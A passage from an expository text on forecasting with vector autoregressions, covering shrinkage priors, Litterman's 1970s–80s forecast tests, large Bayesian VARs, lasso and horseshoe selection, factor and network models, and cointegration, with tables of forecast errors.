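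where each factor is the density that the model would have given to the next observation using only the earlier ones. A very loose prior gets a low score because its early forecasts are erratic, and a very tight one because it cannot learn.

A simplified case shows how to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the data. Suppose an equation has 36 cross-lag coefficients, all with the same prior standard deviation v, and their estimates have independent errors and standard errors of 0.10. The average square of the estimates should be about v² + 0.01, the prior variance plus the sampling variance. If the average square is 0.0225, the marginal likelihood is highest at v = √0.0125, or about 0.11. If it is 0.01 or less, sampling error alone is enough to explain the size of the estimates, and the best v is zero.

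Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, treated the tightness settings as unknown parameters with their own priors. Their forecasts can therefore average over several plausible values of λ instead of relying on one. The computation is quick with a conjugate prior because the marginal likelihood has an exact formula.

The data often determine λ and θ individually less well than their product θλ, which sets the shrinkage of other series' lags. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) searched over both settings in three systems. As λ increased, the best value of θ fell, keeping the product between 0.1 and 0.2. In two of the systems, the marginal likelihood stayed within a factor of ten of its maximum for any λ between 0.15 and 0.3. Setting λ = θ = 0.2 gives a product of 0.04, which would shrink other series' lags much more than the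 best settings in any of these systems.

The marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts all the series together one period ahead. A forecaster who cares about unemployment two years from now can instead choose the λ that best predicts it at that horizon over rolling forecast origins, as with the number of lags.

### Litterman's tests on the 1970s

In 1979, Litterman tested the prior on seven quarterly US series, using six lags and data from 1948 onward. He set θ to 0.2 and forecast up to eight quarters ahead from each quarter between 1971 and 1975, re-estimating the system each time. The table gives the ratio of the RMSFE to that of a no-change forecast, averaged over the eight horizons.

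| Series | Unrestricted VAR | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP growth | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Inflation | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Investment | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Change in inventories | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Commercial paper rate | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Money supply | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

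The unrestricted VAR was less accurate than a no-change forecast for five of the seven series. With the prior at λ = 0.2, only the investment forecasts were still less accurate than no change. The money supply figure makes the model look better than it was, because the series was in levels and grew steadily, so a no-change forecast was very poor.

Litterman did not find the improvement surprising, since the unrestricted system had 43 coefficients per equation. With a suitable λ, the BVAR also beat univariate autoregressions for almost every series and horizon. But nobody could have known the best λ in 1971, so he ran a second test on 1976 to 1979 with the value chosen from the earlier period. Each month he updated the forecasts with the data then available to professional forecasters, and he compared the results with the published forecasts of DRI and Chase Econometrics. The other competitors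 were univariate autoregressions and ARIMA models, which also use past errors to forecast a single series. These are the mean squared errors he reports for forecasts three quarters ahead:

| Forecaster | Real GNP growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 3.05 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| DRI | 2.80 | 1.93 | 0.45 |
| Chase | 3.39 | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| ARIMA | 3.07 | 1.91 | 0.71 |
| Univariate autoregression | 3.40 | 2.74 | 0.49 |

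The BVAR's clearest success was inflation, which it forecast better than all the others at every horizon. For unemployment, the univariate autoregression was slightly more accurate than the BVAR three quarters ahead and much more accurate eight quarters ahead, where its error was 0.46 against the BVAR's 0.96. Even with heavy shrinkage, including the other six series made the long-range unemployment forecasts worse.

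### Five years of live forecasts

Starting in May 1980, Litterman published monthly forecasts from a smaller model with six series and six lags. The series were real GNP, the GNP deflator (a broad price index), business investment, the Treasury bill rate, unemployment and the money supply. He raised θ to 0.3 and made no adjustments by hand.

The first forecast showed unemployment rising from 6.1 per cent to above 11 per cent by the end of 1982. The commercial services DRI, Chase and Wharton expected it to peak between 7.5 and 8.2 per cent. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in late 1982.

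Recipients often complained that the BVAR forecasts looked wild. Litterman suspected that commercial forecasters had a reason to publish less extreme numbers, since a firm whose own model predicted 11 per cent might publish 9 to stay closer to its competitors. The fair test is the average error over the whole period. The table gives root mean squared errors for forecasts made between May 1980 and May 1985, in per cent for GNP and prices and in percentage points for unemployment. One quarter ahead means the current quarter.

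| Series | Quarters ahead | BVAR | Chase | DRI | Wharton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Real GNP | 4 | 1.83 | 2.69 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Real GNP | 8 | 2.96 | 3.58 | 3.65 | 3.48 |
| GNP deflator | 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GNP deflator | 4 | 2.97 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| GNP deflator | 8 | 8.03 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.31 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
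| Unemployment | 4 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Unemployment | 8 | 1.70 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 1.67 |

A year ahead, the BVAR's error for real GNP was 26 per cent smaller than that of the best commercial service. The professionals were better at judging the current quarter, where they could use news that a quarterly model leaves out. For prices, the series it had forecast best in the late 1970s, the BVAR's errors at the longer horizons were about twice as large as the professionals', because it kept predicting that inflation would accelerate.

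Five years contain few independent tests of a two-year forecast. To measure the role of luck, Litterman generated 100 artificial histories from the estimated model and repeated the forecasting exercise on each. The BVAR's price errors were between 2.5 and 3.6 standard errors worse than those of the best competitor. Its advantage never exceeded 1.6 standard errors on real GNP or 1.1 on unemployment. Only the difference on prices is therefore clearly too large to be due to chance.

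He also counted how often each forecaster came closest to the outcome. The BVAR came closest in 34.8 per cent of 1,604 comparisons, DRI in 27.3, Wharton in 21.6 and Chase in 16.4. This count favours a forecaster whose forecasts differ from the others'. If the three commercial forecasts had been identical, an equally accurate BVAR would have come closest half the time.

The record nevertheless supports Litterman's main point about cost. The commercial services charged thousands of dollars a year and relied on expert adjustments that nobody else could reproduce. His model took about three minutes to run on a personal computer of the time, and its accuracy was competitive with theirs overall, except on inflation.

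### Tuning on past data

A strict Bayesian chooses the prior before looking at the data, but Litterman chose λ by comparing past forecasts. He calls this search "quasi-Bayesian" in *Specifying vector autoregressions for macroeconomic forecasting* (1984) and defends it as a way of building a filter that extracts information about the future. Choosing λ by marginal likelihood also uses the data, but it follows a stated rule that the forecaster can repeat at every forecast date.

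The choice of λ mattered little in Litterman's tests, where any value from 0.1 to 0.5 removed most of the unrestricted VAR's excess error for GNP growth and unemployment. The choice of series is harder to defend in a historical test, because a forecaster who knows about the oil shocks of the 1970s will include energy prices. Litterman later found that adding the dollar's exchange rate and stock prices would have cut the model's one-year error for the deflator by 32 per cent. He added them to the model but left its published record unchanged, because he had not thought of them in 1980.

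### A prior without an economic theory

Litterman accepted that no theory of households or firms implies that GNP, unemployment and interest rates each follow their own random walk, and he presented the prior as a practical device. He argued that economists had so many competing theories of the business cycle that a vague prior over many variables described their knowledge better than the large models did by excluding variables from equations entirely. He thought forecasters should still impose a relationship when it was known.

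The prior can also come from economic theory. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, based the prior for a VAR on a small theoretical model of the economy. Their method in effect adds observations simulated from that model to the real data, and adding more of them makes the prior stronger. The forecasts were competitive with standard benchmarks, so theory can supply a workable prior, though this doesn't show that forecasting requires a prior based on theory.

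Ramos argues in *VAR Priors* that the random walk prior succeeds because it limits the damage when the model is wrong in common ways, not because it is realistic. He gives three cases.

In the first, the true coefficients change over time but the forecaster treats them as constant. Pulling estimated own-lag coefficients towards 1 then helps much more when they are too high than it hurts when they are too low, because an estimate above 1 makes the forecasts explode, while wrongly setting the coefficient to 1 does limited harm. Suppose the true value is 0.9 and a series is one point above its mean. After eight quarters, 0.43 points of the gap should remain. A random walk predicts 1 point and misses by 0.57, but an estimate of 1.1 predicts 2.14 points and misses by 1.71.

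In the second case, errors persist from one period to the next. Ramos takes a series with a coefficient of 0.15 on its own lag and an error term with a coefficient of 0.8 on its own past. The correct forecast puts a weight of 0.95 on the first lag of the series and −0.12 on the second, which is close to a random walk. He concludes that the prior moves the estimate in the right direction. His argument is less convincing in a large sample. If no other series matters and the forecaster includes only one lag, the least-squares estimate converges to 0.85, which is the best weight for a one-step forecast from that lag alone. Replacing it with 1 would raise the forecast error variance by 8 per cent.

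His third case is an irrelevant series that follows a random walk. Because the series can wander far from its starting point, even a small false weight on it can eventually cause a large forecast error. The prior reduces this risk by pulling the weight towards zero. Like the argument about explosive coefficients, this is a good reason to use the prior even if one doesn't believe that the economy consists of random walks.

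Shrinkage keeps the coefficients from fitting noise, but it does not by itself widen the forecast intervals when shocks become larger. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, checked whether inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland fell within the forecast distributions as often as it should. The distributions from univariate autoregressions generally passed, but those from BVARs tended to be too narrow. They failed worst for the United States during the 2008 financial crisis, and for the euro area when inflation jumped after the pandemic.

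## Forecasting with dozens of variables: heavier shrinkage, selection and factors

Litterman's forecasting models had six or seven series. When he built a model with forty for policy analysis, he supplemented the prior by excluding most of the series from each equation, leaving about ten in each. For the next two decades most economists kept their VARs to between three and ten series, and those with more data used other methods.

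Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin showed in *Large Bayesian VARs* (2008, journal version 2010) that such exclusions are unnecessary. They forecast with a VAR of 131 series, using only the Minnesota prior and a rule for tightening it as the system grows.

### Why the prior must tighten

If a forecaster keeps the tightness λ fixed while adding series, the prior allows increasingly extreme forecasts. Under the conjugate prior, the coefficient on the first lag of series j in the equation for series i has a standard deviation of λσ_i/σ_j. If n series are each one σ_j above their means, their combined effect on the forecast has a prior standard deviation of λσ_i√n. With λ at 0.2, this is about half of σ_i, the typical surprise in the series being forecast, for seven series and 2.3 times σ_i for 131 series.

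Heavier shrinkage can remove noise while keeping the useful information if the series move together. For example, if 100 series each equal a common business cycle plus independent noise, a forecaster can follow the cycle by putting a weight of 1 on one series or 0.01 on all of them. The second choice reduces the variance of the noise to a hundredth. It also has a much smaller penalty, because the squared weights add up to 0.01 instead of 1. Strong shrinkage therefore removes patterns that depend on a few series and leaves the common movement almost intact. Bańbura and colleagues take this argument from earlier work by two of them with Christine De Mol, which proved it for single regressions with strongly correlated predictors.

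To choose λ, they first estimated a VAR by least squares on employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate, and measured how well it fitted those three series in the 1960s. For each larger system, they then chose the λ that gave the same fit to those series, so that no model could fit better merely by having more coefficients. This gave a λ of 0.262 for seven series, 0.108 for 20 and 0.035 for 131.

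### From three series to 131

Bańbura and colleagues used monthly US series from 1959 to 2003. They gave each model 13 lags and re-estimated it every month on the latest ten years of data. The largest system had 1,704 coefficients per equation and only 120 months of data. The table gives the RMSFE of forecasts for 1971 to 2003 as a ratio to that of a random walk with drift. These ratios are the square roots of the published ratios of mean squared errors. The last three columns use the Minnesota prior together with the prior on sums of coefficients.

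| Series | Months ahead | 3 series, 13 lags, least squares | 3 series, lags chosen by Schwarz | 7 series | 20 series | 131 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 3 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Employment | 12 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Consumer prices | 3 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Consumer prices | 12 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Federal funds rate | 3 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
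| Federal funds rate | 12 | 1.61 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Twenty series are enough to get most of the improvement. The other 111, many of which cover individual sectors, improve the employment forecasts but hardly change those for prices and the interest rate. The three-series VAR with 13 lags is also a weak benchmark, because it has 40 unshrunk coefficients per equation. Choosing its lags with the Schwarz criterion removes much, but not all, of its disadvantage.

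The larger systems needed shrinkage to forecast well. Estimated by least squares, the seven-series VAR with 13 lags had an error for the interest rate a year ahead 6.9 times that of the random walk. Adding the prior on sums to the Minnesota prior also helped, lowering the 131-series model's ratio for the interest rate a year ahead from 1.39 to 0.96.

The large system also changed the estimated effects of monetary policy. Bańbura and colleagues identified the policy shock by assuming that output and prices cannot respond to it within the month. This shock explained 46 per cent of the variance of year-ahead interest rate forecast errors in the three-series model, but 14 per cent in the 131-series model. As in the price puzzle, much of the apparent policy surprise in the small model is probably the central bank's response to news that the model leaves out.

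### Koop's comparison

Koop (2010), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, repeated the exercise with 168 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2008 and four lags. He first transformed the series, mostly into growth rates or changes, so the prior mean of every coefficient was zero. He compared the conjugate prior, which has one tightness setting, with versions closer to Litterman's, which have two. The table gives one-quarter-ahead RMSFEs as ratios to those of a random walk, again converted from mean squared errors. In the two-setting version shown, only the innovations of the three target series can be correlated.

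| Series | Prior | 3 series | 20 series | 40 series | 168 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | One setting | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| GDP growth | Two settings | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Change in inflation | One setting | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Change in inflation | Two settings | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Change in the federal funds rate | One setting | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
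| Change in the federal funds rate | Two settings | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Again, 20 series give nearly all of the gain, and for inflation the full 168 do slightly worse. The older prior with two settings forecasts inflation better at every size. For the other two series, neither prior is consistently better.

The choice of prior matters more for the whole forecast distribution than for point forecasts. Koop scored each distribution by the log of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. For inflation one quarter ahead with 168 series, the conjugate prior scored −322 in total over 156 forecasts and the simplest Minnesota prior −185, so the conjugate model typically gave the outcome less than half as much density. Its point forecasts were only a little worse, but its distributions were much too wide. Koop attributes this to the covariance matrix of the innovations, which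 has 14,196 separate entries. The conjugate model estimates all of them, while the simplest Minnesota prior sets the covariances to zero and takes the variances from univariate autoregressions.

### Setting most coefficients to zero

The Minnesota prior makes coefficients small but never exactly zero. The lasso, a form of penalized regression, can remove them altogether. For each equation it minimizes

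(1/2T) × (sum of squared residuals) + κ × (sum of the absolute values of the lag coefficients)

where a larger κ means a heavier penalty. If the regressors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the solution moves every least-squares estimate towards zero by κ and stops if it gets there. With κ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and an estimate of 0.05 becomes zero. A ridge penalty that also reduced 0.30 to 0.20 would leave the smaller coefficient at 0.033.

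With correlated regressors there is no such simple formula. A computer adjusts one coefficient at a time, holding the rest fixed, and cycles through them until they stop changing. This is fast enough for hundreds of series. The forecaster runs this procedure for a range of κ values and chooses one with an information criterion or rolling forecast origins.

The method assumes that only a few coefficients in each equation matter, a condition Chen and Wang describe as exact or approximate sparsity. Sumanta Basu and George Michailidis, and separately Anders Kock and Laurent Callot, proved in 2015 that the lasso can estimate a large VAR accurately under this assumption. Their error bounds depend strongly on the number of nonzero coefficients but only logarithmically on the total number, so a forecaster can add many irrelevant series with little loss of accuracy.

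The lasso does badly when many small effects add up to a large one, because it removes them one by one. Its choice between neighbouring lags of a persistent series can also change from one sample to the next, because the lags are so similar. And it shrinks large coefficients by the same amount as small ones. Forecasters often reduce this last problem by running ordinary least squares on the regressors the lasso has kept. The usual standard errors from that regression are too small, however, because they don't account for the selection.

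### Dropping distant lags first

An ordinary lasso might keep lag 7 of a series and drop lags 1 to 6, which is rarely plausible. In *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*, Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2020) designed penalties that remove the most distant lags first. For an equation with five lags, the simplest penalty is the sum of five terms: the length (the square root of the sum of squares) of the vector of all the coefficients, the length without lag 1, the length without lags 1 and 2, and so on.

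A coefficient at lag 5 appears in all five terms of the penalty, while one at lag 1 appears only in the first. If an equation's only nonzero coefficient were 0.1, the penalty would be 0.1 if it were at lag 1 and 0.5 if it were at lag 5. Because the lengths are not squared, the penalty can set a whole group to zero at once. When the group from lag 3 onwards is zero, the equation has two lags.

The penalty has three versions. In the simplest, each equation has its own number of lags. Another, modelled on the Minnesota prior, allows a series' own lags to extend one period further than those of other series. The most flexible gives each series its own lag length in each equation. With 20 series and up to four lags, a single equation then has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible combinations of lag lengths. Selecting one with an information criterion would require comparing them all, whereas the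 penalty requires only one minimization for each value of κ.

Nicholson and colleagues report that their penalties gave better forecasts than earlier lasso methods in simulations and in macroeconomic, financial and energy data. The penalties assume that a series has no influence beyond some lag, so they are a poor choice for seasonally unadjusted monthly data in which lag 12 matters but lags 3 to 11 do not.

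### Priors that spare large coefficients

Bayesian versions of selection allow for uncertainty about which coefficients are zero. The prior Koop calls stochastic search variable selection gives each coefficient two normal distributions, one so narrow around zero that the coefficient is practically zero, and one wide. The data determine the probability of each, and the forecast averages over the possibilities.

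Koop compared priors across 24 combinations of series, horizon, estimation window and scoring rule. Selection priors came first in 13 and Minnesota priors in 11. The selection priors did best in small systems and were less reliable in larger ones. Among year-ahead forecasts of the interest rate change from ten-year windows, the best came from a selection prior with three series, which had an RMSFE ratio of 0.74. The same prior with 20 series had a ratio of 1.28.

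They are also slow. For 20 series and four lags, the standard version has to invert a 1,620-by-1,620 matrix thousands of times. A conjugate version is faster, but it must include each lag in every equation or in none.

The horseshoe prior gives coefficient j a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation d_j τ, rather than separate narrow and wide distributions. The scale τ is common to all the coefficients, while d_j is specific to coefficient j. Both have half-Cauchy distributions, which put much of their probability near zero but also allow very large values. A small τ pulls all the coefficients towards zero, but a large d_j can offset this for a coefficient with strong support in the data.

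The horseshoe prior is named after the shape of the distribution it implies for the weight that the combined estimate gives to the data. If τ equals the standard error of the least-squares estimate, this distribution is U-shaped, with a 20 per cent chance that the weight is below 0.1 and a 20 per cent chance that it is above 0.9. The prior therefore favours either shrinking a coefficient almost to zero or leaving it almost unchanged. The Bayesian lasso, which gives each coefficient a Laplace distribution with a sharp peak at zero, lies between the horseshoe and a normal prior. Neither the horseshoe nor the Bayesian lasso sets a coefficient exactly to zero when the forecaster uses the posterior mean.

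### What Katz and Weiss found

Katz and Weiss also compared these priors in their simulations of the harm from three useless lags. The true process always had one lag, and each coefficient had a 70 per cent chance of being zero. They drew the nonzero coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4 and rescaled them to make the system stable. They fitted too many lags to three series in one design, the right number to 20 series in another, and too many to 20 series in a third. Each design had 50 samples, each with 180 observations for estimation and 20 for testing one-step forecasts.

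Besides the Bayesian methods, they tried ordinary ridge regression and a method that shrinks the covariances from which the coefficients are calculated. The table gives the forecast RMSE and, in brackets, how often a 95 per cent interval contained the true coefficient.

| Method | 3 series, 4 lags instead of 1 | 20 series, 1 lag | 20 series, 4 lags instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 0.211 (97%) | 0.325 (95%) | 0.342 (98%) |
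| Bayesian lasso | 0.214 (94%) | 0.326 (95%) | 0.404 (96%) |
| Normal prior | 0.215 (94%) | 0.327 (95%) | 0.418 (96%) |
| Ridge | 0.213 (90%) | 0.327 (84%) | 0.366 (85%) |
| Covariance shrinkage | 0.213 (86%) | 0.327 (94%) | 0.365 (88%) |

The methods forecast almost equally well when there are few series or the right number of lags. They differ more when there are 20 series and three useless lags. In that design, a forecaster who knew the true coefficients would have an error of about 0.316. The horseshoe's error is 8 per cent higher, ridge's 16 per cent and the normal prior's 32 per cent.

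Ridge forecasts reasonably well, but its intervals are too narrow. They account for how much the estimate varies between samples but not for its bias towards zero. If the true coefficient is 0.30 and the ridge estimates average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a typical interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28 and misses the true value. In the hardest design, ridge intervals contained the nonzero coefficients only 67 per cent of the time.

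The horseshoe's intervals contained 98 per cent of the coefficients overall, but only 86 per cent of the nonzero ones, which are usually the ones of interest. The overall figure was high because the intervals contained practically all the zero coefficients. The Bayesian lasso and the normal prior covered 96 per cent of the nonzero coefficients, but their intervals were more than 50 per cent wider.

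The design suits the horseshoe because, on average, only six of the 80 coefficients in each equation of the largest model are nonzero. Katz and Weiss also fixed the ridge penalty and the variance of the normal prior in advance. A better-tuned ridge or a Minnesota prior, which would have shrunk the useless lags, might have come closer to the horseshoe. The horseshoe also had the lowest average error for four Canadian series, at 0.51 against 0.56 for ridge, but that test covered only the four quarters of 2000.

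### A few common movements

Factor models assume that most of the movement in a large panel comes from a few unobserved factors. Each series equals a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder of its own:

x_t = Λ f_t + e_t

Here x_t contains the series, f_t contains a few factors, Λ is the matrix of weights on those factors, and e_t is the vector of remainders. Chen and Wang add that the factors must be strong and the remainders only weakly related to one another.

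A factor-augmented VAR combines such factors with the series to be forecast. Bańbura and colleagues compared their large system with one built as follows:

1. Turn the trending series into changes and scale every series to the same variance.
2. Compute the first one or three principal components, the weighted sums that account for the most variance in the panel.
3. Estimate a small VAR containing employment, consumer prices, the interest rate and these components.

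With three factors and four lags, such a VAR has 25 coefficients per equation, however many series went into the factors, while a four-lag VAR of all 131 series would have 525 per equation.

The 131-series BVAR usually forecast better than the factor model. Three months ahead, its RMSFE ratio for employment was 0.62 with the Minnesota prior alone, against 0.71 for the three-factor model with lags chosen by the Schwarz criterion. For the interest rate a year ahead, the factor model did better, with a ratio of 1.21 against the BVAR's 1.39, but adding the prior on sums of coefficients lowered the BVAR's ratio to 0.96.

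Factor models never came first in Koop's comparisons, and some did very badly. With four lags of the factors and ten-year windows, one had an RMSFE 2.7 times that of a random walk for GDP growth a year ahead. That model estimated 25 coefficients per equation from 40 quarters of data. With one lag, the ratio fell to 1.15, so the number of coefficients seems to have hurt the forecasts more than the factors themselves did.

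Shrinkage and factor models are more similar than these comparisons suggest. Ridge regression in effect converts the regressors into principal components and multiplies each component's estimated effect by S/(S + k), where S is the component's sum of squares and k is the penalty. With k = 100, a strong component with S = 900 keeps 90 per cent of its effect and a weak one with S = 25 keeps 20 per cent. A factor model would keep the strong component's full effect and drop the weak component. This similarity helps to explain why, as Bańbura and colleagues note, earlier work found the two methods about equally accurate in regressions on stationary data.

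A factor model fails when the useful information lies outside the common movements of the series. Principal components summarize the variance of the panel, and the largest source of variance may not be the best predictor. For example, building permits may predict construction well but have little weight in a component dominated by output and employment.

A reduced-rank VAR deals with this by choosing the combinations for their ability to predict. It writes the n × np table of lag coefficients as the product of an n × r table and an r × np table, so all the forecasts depend on the same r combinations of lags. With 20 series, four lags and r = 2, there are 196 free coefficients instead of 1,600, and the least-squares solution comes from a standard matrix decomposition. The restriction is unsuitable for persistent series in levels, because each depends mainly on its own last value, and two combinations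 cannot represent 20 separate last values.

In a compressed VAR, the computer draws the combinations at random. It might turn 80 lags into ten random combinations, estimate the equations on those, repeat with new combinations and average the forecasts, giving more weight to the combinations that fit well. Koop, Dimitris Korobilis and Davide Pettenuzzo applied the method to VARs in 2019. It avoids estimating the combinations and is easy to compute in very large systems. However, it relies on the series sharing so much information that almost any combination contains some of it, and it can obscure a single important predictor.

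### Averaging over lags and neighbours

Sometimes the forecaster already knows which coefficients are likely to be similar. Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms (2026), in *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions*, apply such knowledge to lags in a method called StarTime. StarTime estimates a single equation, but the difficulty of estimating many lag coefficients also arises in every equation of a VAR with many lags.

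StarTime arranges 20 daily lags in a tree, with days grouped into weeks and weeks into a month. Each day's coefficient is the sum of three numbers, one each for the day, its week and the month. A lasso penalty sets many of these numbers to zero. If all five daily numbers in the second week are zero, those five days share one coefficient, so the equation effectively uses the week's total. Another penalty can remove lags altogether.

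Corillon and colleagues ran simulations with 100 observations. When neighbouring lags had equal effects, they estimated the coefficients more accurately than with least squares, ridge or the lasso. When only a few separate lags mattered, StarTime with a least-squares refit matched the lasso.

They then forecast the daily volatility of 30 major US financial assets from 2008 to 2017. The usual model for this task has three regressors: volatility over the past day, week and month. StarTime often recovered this structure from the data, but the usual model still forecast best one day ahead. The gap in accuracy was smaller at longer horizons. They found that extending the search to 40 lags made StarTime less accurate in short samples, so they advise using any available knowledge of the lag length.

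A network linking the series can provide similar information. In a network autoregression, each series depends on its own lags and on the average of its neighbours' lags, and the coefficients on neighbours' lags are the same for every series. *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors* (Kim and Kim, 2026) adds Minnesota-style shrinkage for distant lags and distant neighbours. With 20 series, five lags and neighbours up to three steps away, the model has 115 lag coefficients, compared with 2,000 in an unrestricted VAR.

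On simulated data from random networks, the network model with shrinkage had an RMSE over five periods of 0.39 with 20 observations, against 0.63 for a BVAR. With 160 observations, the gap narrowed to 0.37 against 0.39. These simulations put the BVAR at a disadvantage because the data came from a network model. Wind speeds at 50 weather stations in England and Wales provide a fairer test. The network model's error there was 0.477, compared with 0.490 for a network model without shrinkage and 0.541 for the BVAR, so most of the gain over the BVAR came from using the network. *Long memory network time series* (2025) studies series in which disturbances fade very slowly. In its simulations, network models generally forecast as well as unrestricted vector models or better, and took about a tenth of the computing time.

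All this depends on having the right network. Distances between weather stations are easy to measure, and trade flows might serve for countries, but there is no equally obvious way to link wages, house prices and exchange rates.

### Few strong predictors or many weak ones

The choice between selection and the other methods depends partly on whether the data are sparse, with a few strong predictors, or dense, with many weak ones. For US macroeconomic data, most of the evidence favours dense models. The large BVAR used a λ of 0.035, which nearly rules out a large effect from any single other series, so its gains must have come from many small effects.

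In 2021, Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri used a prior that allowed both selection and shrinkage, and estimated how much of each to use from macroeconomic, financial and microeconomic data. The posterior was usually spread over many models, often with many predictors in each, and was seldom concentrated on one small set of predictors.

A lasso can forecast well even when the true relationship is dense, because when predictors are highly correlated, a few of them can stand in for the rest. Conversely, a ridge regression spreads the effect of one true predictor over everything correlated with it. The three-series selection models that did well a year ahead in Koop's study may therefore reflect the value of simplicity at long horizons rather than a sparse economy. Some forecasters avoid choosing between sparse and dense models by removing the common factors first and fitting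 a sparse VAR to what remains.

The same correlations make it unwise to treat the selected variables as causes. Suppose commodity prices predict inflation with a coefficient of 0.3, and a second series has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with commodity prices. With 120 observations and an error variance of 1, the second series will have the higher correlation with inflation in about 30 per cent of samples, and a method that keeps only the more highly correlated of the two will then choose the wrong one. Even a correctly chosen predictor may not be a cause of inflation.

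### Choosing a method

When the forecaster can name the few series that matter, dropping the rest is the right start. A VAR with three to seven series and lags chosen by the Schwarz criterion is quick to estimate and easy to check, and a larger model is worth using only if it forecasts better. The first series to leave out are the components of totals already in the system. Most of the series that Koop added after the fortieth were such components, and they contributed little.

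With around 20 broad indicators that move together, shrinkage is the best default, and it is worth setting the tightness separately for a variable's own lags and the lags of other variables. With a hundred series or more, the conjugate prior is much easier to compute, but its forecast distributions need checking. In both cases, λ has to fall as series are added, and a prior on the sums of coefficients helps a good deal at longer horizons.

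Selection makes more sense when the series have little in common, such as the sales of many unrelated products, or when somebody needs a short list of predictors to monitor. If the main doubt is how many lags to include, a penalty that drops distant lags first is better than an ordinary lasso. The horseshoe prior is a good choice when a few effects are large and the forecaster also wants to measure the uncertainty about them.

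Factors suit a forecaster who needs predictions for only a few series and wants the other hundred only for information. They take little computation and reduce the problem to a small VAR, which still needs few lags or some shrinkage. When the connections between the series are reliably known, a network restriction can help more than any of these methods, especially with short samples.

It is rarely obvious from the data in advance which method to choose, and Koop found that no prior consistently forecast best. A sensible approach is to test two or three of these methods on the same rolling forecast origins, at the horizon of interest, and average their forecasts if their errors are close.

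## Trends, shared long-run relations and unstable periods

Shrinkage, selection and factors limit the harm from having too many coefficients, but they cannot correct a misspecified model. An ordinary VAR can be misspecified when the series have trends, or when its coefficients or the typical size of the shocks change over time.

### Levels or changes

Economists often remove a trend by differencing, which replaces each value of a series with its change since the previous period. For a series in logs, the change is approximately the growth rate. If the series is a random walk, its changes are stationary and the usual tests apply.

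Differencing keeps the short-run movements but discards the level. In the earlier example, inflation is at 4 per cent, with a long-run mean of 2.5 per cent and a coefficient of 0.8 on its own lag, so the right forecast for two years ahead is 2.75 per cent. A forecaster who looks only at past changes cannot tell that 4 per cent is high, and may well forecast 4 per cent again.

Working with levels has its own danger, spurious regression, in which unrelated series appear to be related. In 1974 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks with 50 observations each and regressed one on the other. The usual t-test was significant for about three quarters of the pairs. Two series that wander far from their starting points will usually seem to move together, or in opposite directions, over any one sample.

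A VAR in levels is less exposed to this because each equation contains the series' own lag. With enough data, least squares gives that lag a weight near 1 and an unrelated series a weight near 0. In short samples, however, least squares underestimates persistence, so the forecasts return to a fixed mean that the series do not have. The forecaster can prevent this by differencing the series, or by keeping the levels and using the Minnesota prior, which is centred on random walks. The prior is usually better if the levels may contain useful information, because the data can outweigh it. A forecaster who differences should also change the prior mean of each own first lag from 1 to 0, as Koop did.

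### Two series that share a trend

Levels matter most when several series follow the same trend. Suppose that consumption and income both wander like random walks, but consumption never strays far from its usual share of income. Take both in logs, multiplied by 100 so that differences are roughly percentages, and scale them so that the usual gap is zero. Leaving out trend growth, let the equations be

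consumption_t = 0.8 consumption_(t-1) + 0.2 income_(t-1) + u_1t

income_t = 0.1 consumption_(t-1) + 0.9 income_(t-1) + u_2t

Subtracting last quarter's value from both sides of each equation gives

Δconsumption_t = −0.2 gap_(t-1) + u_1t

Δincome_t = 0.1 gap_(t-1) + u_2t

where Δ means the change since last quarter and the gap is consumption minus income. This is the error-correction form. If consumption is too high, it tends to fall and income tends to rise. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to the gap:

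gap_t = 0.7 gap_(t-1) + u_1t − u_2t

The gap is stationary although neither series is, and econometricians then call the series cointegrated. If consumption is now 3 per cent above its usual relation to income, the forecasts are:

| Quarters ahead | Consumption | Income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (now) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
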